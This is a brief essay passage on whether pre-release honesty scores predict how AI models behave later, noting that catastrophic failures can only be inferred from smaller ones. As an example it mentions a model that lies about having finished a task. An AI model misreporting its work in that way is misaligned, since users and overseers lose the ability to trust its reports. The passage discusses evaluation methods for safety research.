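The most convincing evidence would be successful prediction. If models with better honesty scores before release later made fewer false claims to users than equally capable models with worse scores, the score would be measuring something that matters outside the test. There is no such record for catastrophic failures, which developers are trying to prevent. They can study only smaller failures, like a model that lies about having finished a task, and infer how likely the larger ones are. That inference extends well beyond what anyone has observed, as Wedgwood's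 estimates of furnace temperatures did.
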